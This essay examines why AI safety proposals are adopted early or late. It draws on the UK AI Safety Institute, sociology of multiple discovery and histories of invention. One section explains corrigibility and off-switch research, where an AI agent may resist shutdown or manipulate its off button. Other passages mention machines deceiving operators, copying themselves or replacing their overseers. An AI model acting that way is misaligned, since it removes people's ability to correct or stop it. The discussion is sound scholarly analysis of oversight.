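# Why AI safety proposals are adopted early, late or not at all

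## What it means for a proposal to be early or late

An AI safety proposal is a stated measure for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, specific enough that an outsider can tell whether anyone has adopted it. It might be a test that companies run before releasing a system, or an office that a government sets up to study the dangers. Some proposals are adopted within months, others only after decades. Sociologists of science and policy researchers studied such delays long before the question arose for AI, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from their work.

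One of the longer waits began with *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker. Good returned to his earlier argument that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human being at every intellectual task, would arrive within a few decades. In a passage reproduced in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he wrote that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped the implications and safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980, and to that end wrote that "an association for considering it should be started".

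On 2 November 2023 the British government launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced AI models, and described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, quoted Good in her foreword to the founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), though for a remark about taking science fiction seriously. The launch came fifty-three years after Good's proposal. The dates alone don't show whether Good was too early, the government was too late, or both.

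### Which two dates

A lag is the time between two dated steps in a proposal's history. The lag from first statement to first uptake is fifty-three years, where uptake means adoption by a body able to carry the proposal out. Other steps have dates too, so a proposal can have more than one lag.

| Step | What has to happen | Good's association, or its nearest relative |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | Someone describes the measure specifically enough for others to check on it | 1970 |
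| Detailed design | Someone works out the tasks, powers, staff and money | 2023 and after, as the UK institute took shape |
| First uptake | A body able to carry out the measure adopts it | April or November 2023 |
| Wide uptake | Many of the bodies that could adopt it do so | Under way by May 2024 |
| Binding rule | A law or regulation obliges someone to comply | Not part of the founding |
| Abandonment | An adopter repeals or drops the measure | None; a new name in early 2025 |

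Few proposals take these steps in order, and many never take them all. The AI Safety Institute, for example, admitted after a year that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be, so the detailed design came with the uptake or after it. The proposal would count as fast if measured from that design.

The date of first uptake also depends on what counts as uptake. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the press release of 2 November, says that the institute grew out of an existing Frontier AI Taskforce, which the founding paper calls the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, dates the taskforce's work from April 2023. Either body could therefore be counted as the first uptake, and their dates are seven months apart. Wide uptake followed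 quickly. Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute* lists press reports from May 2024 that world leaders had agreed to launch a network of such institutes. If uptake means a binding rule, the institute does not count, because the founding paper states that it is not a regulator and will take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The same history can therefore give a lag of half a century, a lag of half a year, or a lag that had not ended.

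The starting date is the least certain, because "first statement" means only the earliest one found so far. For example, *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, suggested that Gettier problems came about 2,300 years late. These are counterexamples, published in 1963, to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which goes back to Plato. The first commenter pointed to examples from as early as 770 CE, which shortened the lag by about twelve centuries. Muehlhauser calls his own timeline incomplete, so 1970 is also provisional.

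It is also not obvious that the 53 years begin and end with the same proposal. Good asked for an association to consider the question, which a dozen academics with a newsletter could have provided without any government involvement. The 53 years end with a state laboratory that has priority access to a supercomputer. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, warns against conflating different things in this way in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress. People sometimes credit antiquity with the steam engine because Hero of Alexandria described a small device that steam caused to spin. Crawford cites an analysis on which James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. The two machines fit the same description but have very little else in common. If a private association satisfies Good's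 proposal, the proposal may have first been adopted well before 2023, so 53 years is best read as an upper limit.

### Ahead of their time, of it, and behind it

The economist Alex Tabarrok sorted ideas by their timing in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010). Some are ahead of their time, like Charles Babbage's analytical engine or Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter. Others are of their time, or "in the air", and several people often reach them at once, as with calculus and the telephone. Tabarrok was looking for ideas behind their time, which people could have had much earlier but did not. His main example is experimental economics, which he thinks Adam Smith could have invented but which took off only in the 1960s. Another is randomised trials, which he can imagine one of Aristotle's students recommending.

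Tabarrok also noticed a handicap peculiar to such ideas, which is that their advocates have to explain why nobody has done the thing before if it is so good. He wondered whether this is why social innovations so often come late. His suggestion matters here because most AI safety proposals are social innovations (an office, a reporting duty, an agreement between companies), but he gave no evidence for it.

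The available evidence is about machines, and it suggests the opposite. In a sequel, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two*, Tabarrok reports that Brian Potter used the language model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not. Powered flight needed an engine with enough power for its weight, which appeared around 1880, so the Wright brothers in 1903 were at most a decade and a half behind the earliest feasible date. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were among the few that came very late. These are a language model's judgements about counterfactual history and deserve some caution. They also depend on identifying the missing part and when it appeared, and it's much less clear what the equivalent of the engine would be for a safety institute.

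Tabarrok's categories depend on when somebody has an idea. A proposal's adoption can also be early or late, so the same proposal can be ahead of its time when its author states it and behind its time when a government adopts it.

### Premature and overdue

Calling a neglected idea premature may only restate that people neglected it. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, tried to avoid this circularity in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He considered a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connected its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

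Stent's chief example is the 1944 discovery by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA is the hereditary material in bacteria. Geneticists discussed the result, Stent says, but could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing mention. Biologists had long pictured DNA as a monotonous chain that repeated the same four units in every organism, and such a molecule could not carry information. By 1950, Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary between organisms. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published further evidence for DNA in 1952, it had an immediate effect.

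A premature claim can be true, and Stent carefully distinguished prematurity from falsehood. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later volume of replies, presents him as also thinking it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. Ignoring a premature safety measure is riskier, since the danger may arrive before scientists have the knowledge they lack.

Fourteen years after Stent, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the opposite case. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, asked what would justify scientists in feeling surprised that a discovery had not come sooner. They set three conditions:

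- the methods available at the earlier date would have sufficed to make it;
- working scientists of that date could have understood it;
- they could also have appreciated its implications.

The example was Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes, a form of sex. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when another researcher had already used drug resistance to mark bacterial strains. Almost nobody looked for gene exchange in the 38 years between. Textbooks taught that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and even the name used to classify them meant "fission fungi". Neither bacteriologists, who studied disease, nor geneticists, who preferred larger organisms, took up the question.

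Both definitions need some adjustment to fit proposals, because a scientist can accept a result without anyone's permission, but a safety measure needs a body with the authority to adopt it. A proposal is premature if someone makes it before the knowledge, systems or institutions it needs exist. It is overdue (or "postmature") if someone could usefully have made or adopted it well before anyone did.

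### What a long lag leaves open

Let *s* be the year in which someone first states a proposal and *u* the year of first uptake. Let *r* be the year from which adopting it would have done some good. If *r* falls between the other two, the lag divides into two parts:

*u* − *s* = (*r* − *s*) + (*u* − *r*)

The first part is how long the proposal was premature, and the second is how long it was ready but not adopted. Suppose that an institute like the British one could have done nothing useful before 2020 because there were no models worth testing. Then Good was 50 years early and the government was three years late. Suppose instead that some kind of body could have done useful work from the start. Then *r* is 1970 and all 53 years count as delay. (If *r* comes before *s*, people were late even in making the proposal.) The total is the same in every case, so a long lag doesn't prove that a proposal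 was early or that its adoption was late.

Some of the second part is normal delay. Crawford thinks it unsurprising for an invention to reach the market a decade or more after a key enabling technology, or two or three decades after an enabling scientific discovery. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for public bodies, which take less engineering to create than a new machine but probably more agreement.

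We can find *s* and *u* in archives, but not *r*, because it describes a history that did not happen. Zuckerman and Lederberg concede this for late discoveries, which they call a matter of "retrospective conjecture", but they hold that prematurity can be observed in the historical record. This seems wrong, or at least too quick, because the record shows that a discovery was neglected but not why. One of Stent's critics blamed the neglect of Avery on his quiet, self-effacing manner, and Stent answered that the obstacle was what geneticists then believed about DNA. He was claiming, in effect, that a louder Avery would have fared no better. That is also a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it, since at least one person could build on the discovery almost at once. Lederberg, then a student in New York, read Avery's paper promptly, and it sharpened his interest in how bacteria reproduce.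 By July 1945 he had a worked-out plan for the experiment that succeeded the next year.

The claim about 1908 also has weaknesses. With the techniques of 1946, only about five per cent of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* show any exchange of genes. An earlier researcher who picked a single strain at random would probably have seen no exchange, and that failure would have seemed to confirm the doctrine.

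Stent and his successors also disagree about whether anyone can make these judgments in time to act on them. Zuckerman and Lederberg say that both kinds of mistiming can be recognized only in retrospect, but Stent thought he could use his criterion on current work. He applied it to experiments of his time in which psychologists claimed to transfer memories between animals by injecting tissue extracts. Whether or not the claim was true, he said, it had no connection to anything known about the brain. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI proposals, and the methods for deciding when a lag is too long need separate discussion.

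### Could have and should have

Showing that people *could* have adopted a proposal earlier does not show that they *should* have. The *Daily Nous* post distinguishes what was possible from what it is reasonable to expect of particular people at a particular time. Linus Pauling said that he could have found the alpha helix, a basic structure in proteins, eleven years sooner with a few hours' work. But he had spent those years on problems that looked more important and more feasible, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. Similarly, a young bacteriologist in 1910 had good reason to avoid an experiment that would most likely have produced a negative result that proved nothing.

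What people "should have" done therefore depends on what they had reason to believe at the time, what the measure would have cost, and what else they would have done with the effort. Good argued this way himself. He repeated his forecast of a machine within a few decades, but his case for the association did not depend on it. He argued that the stakes made the question worth taking up even if an early arrival was unlikely. One can accept that reasoning and still think that a testing laboratory in 1970 would have been a waste of money.

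### Technical and social readiness

A proposal is technically ready when the systems, measurements and knowledge it needs are available. Readiness depends heavily on the version of the proposal. The British institute set out to measure whether models could help an attacker, deceive their operators or copy themselves, and in 1970 there was nothing to measure. An association to consider the problem needed much less. Good had already reasoned on paper that switching off the power might fail, because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, have them well paid, and later replace them with robots. Readiness also comes in degrees. The 2023 founding paper warned that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities and ruled out certifying any system as "safe", but the government went ahead with evaluations it knew were incomplete.

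Social readiness means that the people who must adopt a proposal recognise the problem and have the authority and will to act. Good's association could have managed with a few willing colleagues, but a state institute needed ministers who took the danger seriously, a budget, and companies prepared to hand over their models. In the foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, "a Sputnik moment for humanity". This is a politician's phrase in a document meant to justify a new public body, so it is weak evidence about causes. By the government's own account, though, its surprise came with a product launch in November 2022, less than a year before the institute opened and more than four decades after the deadline Good had hoped for.

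## Independent invention: do ideas arrive when conditions allow?

If Good had not proposed an association for considering intelligent machines in 1970, someone else might have done so a few years later, or nobody might have for decades. One theory in the sociology of science suggests the first is more likely. Scientists working separately repeatedly make the same discoveries, and several sociologists inferred that a discovery comes once enough is known to make it, regardless of who does. Applied to safety proposals, the theory implies that when an idea is first proposed depends mostly on the state of the field and only a little on the author.

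### The case for inevitability

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber put the theory in its boldest form in 1917. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace had both arrived at natural selection, and Kroeber thought that if both had died young, somebody else would soon have published it. His most striking example was heredity. Gregor Mendel published his laws in 1865 to little notice, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at them within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber wrote that without those three, six others would have announced the laws within a year. Mendel's earlier work contradicts Kroeber's further claim that the discovery dates from 1900 because it could have happened only then. But the example does suggest that biologists could do little with the laws in 1865 and were almost bound to find them by 1900.

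In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly's (2010) book on how technology develops, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

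The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery that several people make independently a *multiple*, and one that only one person makes a *singleton*. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) treated multiples as the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. One piece of evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

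Merton also cited scientists' worry about priority, which the historian John Hedley Brooke ranks among Merton's more plausible arguments. If researchers race to publish, they presumably expect a rival to make the same discovery. A singleton, a discovery made only once, is then a multiple that the winner forestalled by publishing first. But the racing shows only that scientists believe they have rivals, which doesn't establish that every discovery had one.

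Many people have independently proposed the theory that discoveries come when conditions allow. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, lists Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among those who came upon it before him. In his version, discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem.

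### How many people are looking, and who is listening

The second ingredient makes the theory much weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests, as Merton knew. Historians of a multiple know who succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton concluded that a funding agency that gives only one grant for each problem, to avoid "wasteful duplication", may make a nearly certain discovery far from certain.

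The anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser made a similar point in his 1917 reply to Kroeber, reprinted in *Responses to "The Superorganic"* (Goldenweiser and Sapir, 2013). He agreed that an invention approaches certainty when the knowledge exists and many people concentrate on the problem. When few people do, the probability may be very low, but an exceptional person can still make the invention by what is, from the culture's point of view, an accident.

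Edward Sapir replied in the same volume that Kroeber had made things easy for himself by choosing scientific theories and machines as his examples. People who investigate the objective world tend to reach the same conclusions because that world is fixed. Religion, philosophy and art constrain people much less, so individual temperament counts for more. AI safety proposals include both kinds of idea. A theorem about how a learning system responds to interruption is true or false regardless of who proves it, but nothing in nature determines the powers of a safety institute.

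Merton's other qualification is that a published discovery can go unnoticed and enter the science only when somebody else makes it again. He compared the first publication to a signal lost in the noise of a large information system. On this view, repetition is useful because a discovery is more likely to be noticed when more people announce it. Repetition also gives some evidence that the claim is true, though Merton noted that people have independently arrived at errors as well.

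### What chance alone would produce

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist, argued from the late 1970s that luck could produce the pattern that others had taken for destiny. Suppose that *n* researchers could make a certain discovery and that each has a small probability *p* of doing so, regardless of the others. The expected number of discoverers is then *m* = *np*. When *n* is large and *p* is small, the probability that exactly *k* people make the discovery is approximately

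P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which also describes how many rare accidents happen on a stretch of road in a year. If *m* is 1, the probability that no one succeeds, P(0), is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability that exactly one person succeeds, P(1), is the same. The remaining 26% is the probability that two or more people succeed.

| Expected discoverers (*m*) | Nobody succeeds | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of the discoveries somebody makes |
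|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Even when multiples make up 42% of the discoveries in the record, more than a third of the discoveries that people could have made are missing from it. Simonton called these "nulltons". Nobody writes the history of something that nobody found, so a historian who sees only the successes will conclude that discoveries happen reliably.

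One can estimate *m* without seeing the nulltons, because the formula fixes the ratio of triplets to doublets at *m*/3. In Ogburn and Thomas's list, by a rough count, about 90 entries name two claimants and about 35 name three, which puts *m* at a little over 1. If the discoveries had been nearly inevitable, *m* would have been much larger, and triplets would have been at least as common as doublets. However, with *m* that low, about three entries should have five or more claimants, but about a dozen do, including the telescope and the thermometer. A likely reason is that *m* varies, because famous problems draw more people than obscure ones.

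Simonton concluded that multiples are to be expected when many people try with modest odds of success, and that they don't show that the spirit of the age makes any particular discovery inevitable. He seems right that lists of multiples can't show inevitability. Conditions still matter, though, because *p* is zero until the necessary knowledge exists. The 37% figure also isn't a measurement. In 1986 Simonton ran six simulations that added complications such as researchers hearing of one another's successes and failures. They all gave the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on but differed in the number of nulltons, so that number can't be worked out from the recorded discoveries.

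### Counting duplicates in modern science

Lists of famous discoveries made independently by more than one person show that this can happen, but measuring how often it does requires counting ordinary discoveries too. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, collected several such counts in *How common is independent discovery?*, and most of them show a low rate.

The oldest estimate of how often scientists are beaten to a result comes from Hagstrom, who surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Sixty-three per cent said it had happened to them at least once, so the worry about priority that Merton noticed had some basis. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.

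Hill and Stein reached a similar figure from much better data. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually deposit a finished structure in a central data bank, in confidence, before they publish. Researchers can therefore use the deposits, rather than anyone's memory, to identify when two teams were working on the same or closely related proteins. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. In Simonton's formula, that share of multiples corresponds to an *m* of about 0.06, which would mean that around 94% of the equally accessible structures went unsolved in the period. This estimate depends heavily on Simonton's model, because a team that hears of a rival's success may abandon its own attempt, which then never appears in the data.

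Estimates from other methods vary more widely. Painter and colleagues studied technical terms that entered the evolutionary medicine literature between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 that lasted, 197 (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy considers the percentage too high because some of those papers share an author. Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, out of 29.3 million papers, but his method misses duplicates among papers with few citations. For patents, Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 decisions in disputes over who invented something first, equivalent to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

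Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if its first discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. Periods when war separated scientists provide a rough check. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides published on increasingly different topics. At the end of the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him and everyone he could find to ask in America for twenty years. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

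Important ideas are more likely to be discovered independently. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins with more than one discoverer collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability of a twenty-year wait falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that when people can see that an idea will be important, science has plenty of others who could discover it. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are more easily missed or delayed, because few people are looking for them.

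### Are they really the same idea?

Crawford's warning about Hero's engine and Watt's applies to the lists too. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, made a similar point in 1978 about the steam turbine. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented "the steam turbine", but their machines were different. De Laval's drove a single wheel with a very fast jet of steam, whereas Parsons's let the steam expand gradually through many stages.

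The economist Don Patinkin was stricter still. He had investigated whether Michał Kalecki in Poland, or a group of economists in Stockholm, anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. In 1983 he proposed crediting people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, rather than a remark that looks significant to readers who already know the theory. He found that neither Kalecki nor the Stockholm group passed this test.

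Defenders of multiples can fairly reply that the right level of detail depends on what one wants to explain. The work of De Laval and Parsons is good evidence that several engineers were pursuing the same opportunity, even if it is poor evidence that a particular machine was inevitable. The problem is also smaller for the modern counts, because two teams determining the structure of the same protein are looking for the same answer.

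The dispute also has a statistical version. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued that a different model fits the historical lists better than Simonton's. In their model, each announcement of a discovery makes another announcement of it less likely, because people who hear the news stop looking. This is plainly more realistic than a model without communication. Simonton in effect replied with his simulations, in which communication left the visible distribution unchanged. If so, the historical lists are weak evidence for either model over the other, and independence has to be established case by case.

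### Three papers about the off switch

Between late 2014 and late 2016, three groups published mathematical work on how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. This looks like the kind of independent invention that Ogburn and Thomas collected examples of.

A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it once it is off, so a capable system might have a reason to prevent its shutdown. *Corrigibility*, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong presented at a workshop in January 2015, sets out this problem. A corrigible system is one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper considers an agent with one goal for normal operation and another, to shut down, that applies if someone presses a button. If the agent expects to score higher under the first goal, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it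 expects to score higher under the second, it will try to get the button pressed. One remedy is to add a compensating term so that the agent expects the same score either way. But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working, or to fit one to any other agents it builds. *Corrigibility* concludes that no proposal it examined had all the desired properties.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied systems that learn from rewards. They imagined a warehouse robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. These interruptions may unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside, because going out often ends without a reward. They proved that some learning methods avoid this bias. One of them, Q-learning, estimates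 the value of the best next action, whatever the system actually does next, so forced interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game*, released in November 2016. Their robot is uncertain about *U*, the value its owner places on an action. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average over the possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. The robot can also wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows what she wants will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, if *U* is equally likely to be 4 or −2, acting is worth 1 on average, switching off 0 and waiting 2. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain about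 *U*, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes.

The groups knew of one another, so the three discoveries may not have been independent. Armstrong co-wrote the first two papers and had already described the idea of making an agent indifferent in a 2010 technical report. Orseau and Armstrong cite *Corrigibility*, and the Berkeley paper cites both earlier papers. The groups also met in mid-2016, when Hadfield-Menell spoke about the off switch at a series of talks in Berkeley hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the two organisations whose researchers wrote *Corrigibility*. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, made grants to both Russell and Fallenstein.

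The later papers are more than offshoots. Orseau brought interests of his own, having published work with Mark Ring in 2011 on whether artificial agents would try to survive and keep their code intact. The three answers also differ at least as much as the turbines do. Soares and his colleagues change the agent's goals, Orseau and Armstrong examine how it learns, and the Berkeley group makes it uncertain about its goal. As statements of the problem, though, the papers are best counted as one, because they came out of the same conversation. In Simonton's notation, *k* is closer to 1 than to 3, so the papers are not three separate pieces of evidence that many people were close to the idea.

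That result fits Merton's theory better than three independent discoveries would have. The theory applies when many investigators attend to a problem. That condition wasn't met in 2014, when probably only a few dozen people worked on such questions and most of them could easily have known one another. The theory therefore doesn't imply that anyone else would have formalised the shutdown problem by 2016 if this group had not.

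### Butler, Wiener and Good

The general warning behind the shutdown problem is much older, and here the dates are far enough apart to make independent rediscovery plausible.

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper titled "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day hold supremacy over people, and he recommended destroying all of them immediately. Butler was at least half joking, but he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed almost three centuries of inventions for fear that machines would come to rule them.

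In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a more technical warning in *Science*. He argued that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so its makers had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later, Good gave his first account of the ultraintelligent machine, which he argued could design still better machines.

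The timing gives the theory some support. Butler wrote during the age of steam, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and his argument draws on both. Wiener and Good wrote within about two decades of the first stored-program computers. Alan Turing spoke in the same period, saying in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. They could all give the warning before any system was dangerous, because they needed only a machine that could plausibly improve.

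But these warnings were connected. Turing referred to *Erewhon* by name in his talk. Good had discussed with Turing, his fellow codebreaker, whether machines could think, and Wiener discussed cybernetics with Turing on a visit to England in 1947. Wiener might have reached his conclusion without any of this, and his emphasis on mistaken purposes is his own. Still, one can safely count at most two or three partly independent warnings in a century. Even that count has the same fault as the old lists, because people assembled the sequence later by looking for precursors of a concern they already had.

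At least one of the best-informed readers in the field understood Wiener's warning and thought it was wrong, so Merton's explanation that early warnings get lost in the noise mostly does not apply to it. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in *Science* within months. Samuel wrote that a machine does not possess a will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Repeating a warning helps much less when people have understood it and disagree than when they have missed it, particularly if there is no machine on which either side could test its view.

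Wiener's article eventually found receptive readers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell opened another 2016 paper, on robots that learn what people want, by quoting his sentence about purposes. They got the point from reading Wiener rather than rediscovering it, and by then they had the mathematics to build on it.

Butler, Wiener and Good also proposed different remedies. Butler wanted people to destroy all machines, Wiener wanted engineers to take more care over the purposes they give machines, and Good wanted an association. By Patinkin's standard, they shared a worry but had three different messages. Only Good's proposal resembles the institutions that governments later set up. The shared worry is therefore weak evidence about when anyone was bound to propose a particular remedy.

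### From having an idea to acting on it

Merton's two conditions, knowledge and attention, partly explain when people have ideas. Institutions act for other reasons, and Ogburn treated these subjects separately. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), he studied the origins, diffusion and effects of inventions, and used a separate concept, cultural lag, for society's slowness in adjusting to them.

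In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The bill required only that a company be able to switch its model off, while the papers of 2015 and 2016 had tried to provide a model that would never resist. By then people had been discussing how to switch off a dangerous machine for more than seventy years, so no one needed to rediscover the idea. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were being used in risky settings.

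## Technical readiness: proposals that must wait for the technology

SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by how much computation was used to train them. No legislator in Good's day could have written such a rule, because nobody yet knew that the amount of computation would help predict what a model could do. A proposal like this has to wait for the technology, however keen its supporters are. Writers on the history of invention have studied such waits, and most of their findings apply to safety proposals, with one important exception.

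### When the clock starts

Crawford (2022) argues that inventions that seem to have taken a long time often didn't, because the delay should be counted only from when the invention was technically possible and had a market. Technical possibility can depend on science, components, materials or manufacturing methods. Nobody could make an electric light before the discovery of electromagnetism, for example, or build skyscrapers before steel girders became cheap. A market means people who will pay what the invention costs. Koreans had movable type before Gutenberg, but Crawford counts their press among the inventions that never caught on because there was no market for them.

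Once both gates are open, somebody still has to get the idea, find time and money, and work through the failures. Crawford thinks the length of this stage depends on how much effort goes into research, how quickly researchers hear of one another's work, how large the opportunity is, whether the invention goes against custom, and chance. He is therefore not surprised that more than fifty years passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, or that several years passed between the first popular smartphones and the first successful ride-hailing apps. He estimates that a normal wait was decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and is years now.

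A safety proposal is technically possible when there is a system to apply it to and a way to check compliance. It also needs a body with a reason to adopt it, rather than a market. That body might be a government that fears an accident or a company that wants to reassure its customers.

Suppose a suitable system first exists in year *a* and a way to measure compliance in year *b*. The proposal is technically ready from the later of the two:

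*r* = max(*a*, *b*)

Suppose the technology a proposal needs is ready in year *r*, and the chance of adoption in each year after that is *h*. The further wait then averages about 1/*h* years, which is 20 years if *h* is 5% and two years if it is 50%. The formula is crude, but it shows why campaigning can be useless in one decade and decisive in the next. Campaigning can raise *h*, but only building the missing system or measurement can bring *r* forward.

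The exception concerns the market. Crawford counts delay from when buyers appear, which loses little because an invention that nobody will buy is usually not worth making. But a safety measure may be worth a great deal to people who have no say in its adoption. If delay were counted only from when a government had a reason to act, a government that ignored an obvious danger for thirty years would never be late. For safety proposals, delay should be counted from technical readiness and include the wait for a willing adopter.

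### What 190 inventions suggest

In the 2026 study that Tabarrok reported, Potter estimated the delay between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it. For each of 190 inventions, Potter had Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's AI model, estimate the earliest date when people could plausibly have made it and the earliest date when making it would have been straightforward. Potter had the model assume a workshop with five years to spend on the problem, because a workshop with unlimited time could first invent any missing parts, which would leave the question without a clear answer. Potter also ran checks on the estimates.

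Of the 166 inventions with dates, 64% appeared within 50 years of the plausible date and 90% within 50 years of the straightforward one. For 18%, the average gap was more than 100 years. Most inventions therefore appeared fairly soon after people could easily have made them, but a sizeable minority took much longer. But fifty years is a coarse unit for AI, because every proposal about large language models would pass that test today, even if governments had ignored it since the first such model appeared.

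S. Colum Gilfillan, a sociologist who worked with Ogburn, started the clock much earlier, at the first thought of an invention. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) he gave these average intervals:

| From | To | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First thought | First working machine or patent | 176 years |
| First working machine or patent | First practical use | 24 years |
| First practical use | Commercial success | 14 years |
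| Commercial success | Important use | 12 years |

More than three-quarters of the 226 years pass before anything works. The last three intervals add up to 50 years, which Gilfillan gave as the usual time from the first serious work to important use. This is compatible with Potter's result, because people can imagine a machine centuries before they have the parts and then build it within decades of getting them. But a few very old dreams, such as flying, can raise the average by many decades, and Gilfillan could include only ideas that eventually succeeded. We also can't tell from his figures how much of the 176 years people spent waiting for missing parts and how much they wasted.

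### Why medicine was late, and the surgical mask

Medicine did worse than other fields in Potter's study, probably because doctors lacked theories more often than they lacked materials. A rolled sheet of paper works as a stethoscope, but a doctor will want one only if he thinks chest sounds reveal a particular disease. Doctors also get poorer feedback. The owner of a pump can see at once if it doesn't work, but patients recover or die for many reasons, so a doctor can use a worthless treatment for a lifetime without finding out.

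The surgical mask is the most useful of these cases for thinking about AI. Its materials are ancient, and mouth coverings existed before surgeons had been given a reason to wear them to protect patients. In 1836 the British surgeon Julius Jeffreys invented a respirator that covered the mouth and protected the wearer from the cold. Imperial College London's *Masks and health* (2020) quotes praise for how the respirator made every breath feel like summer air, which was a comfort to people with tuberculosis or asthma.

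That reason came from bacteriology. According to Schlich and Strasser's *Making the medical mask* (2022), Johannes Mikulicz, a surgeon at the University of Breslau, began wearing gauze over his nose and mouth during operations in 1897 to stop microorganisms passing from him to his patients. He drew on experiments by his colleague Carl Flügge, who was studying how exhaled droplets spread infection. Schlich and Strasser stress that the two men worked in a place that favoured cooperation between disciplines, which fits Crawford's point about how quickly researchers hear of one another's work.

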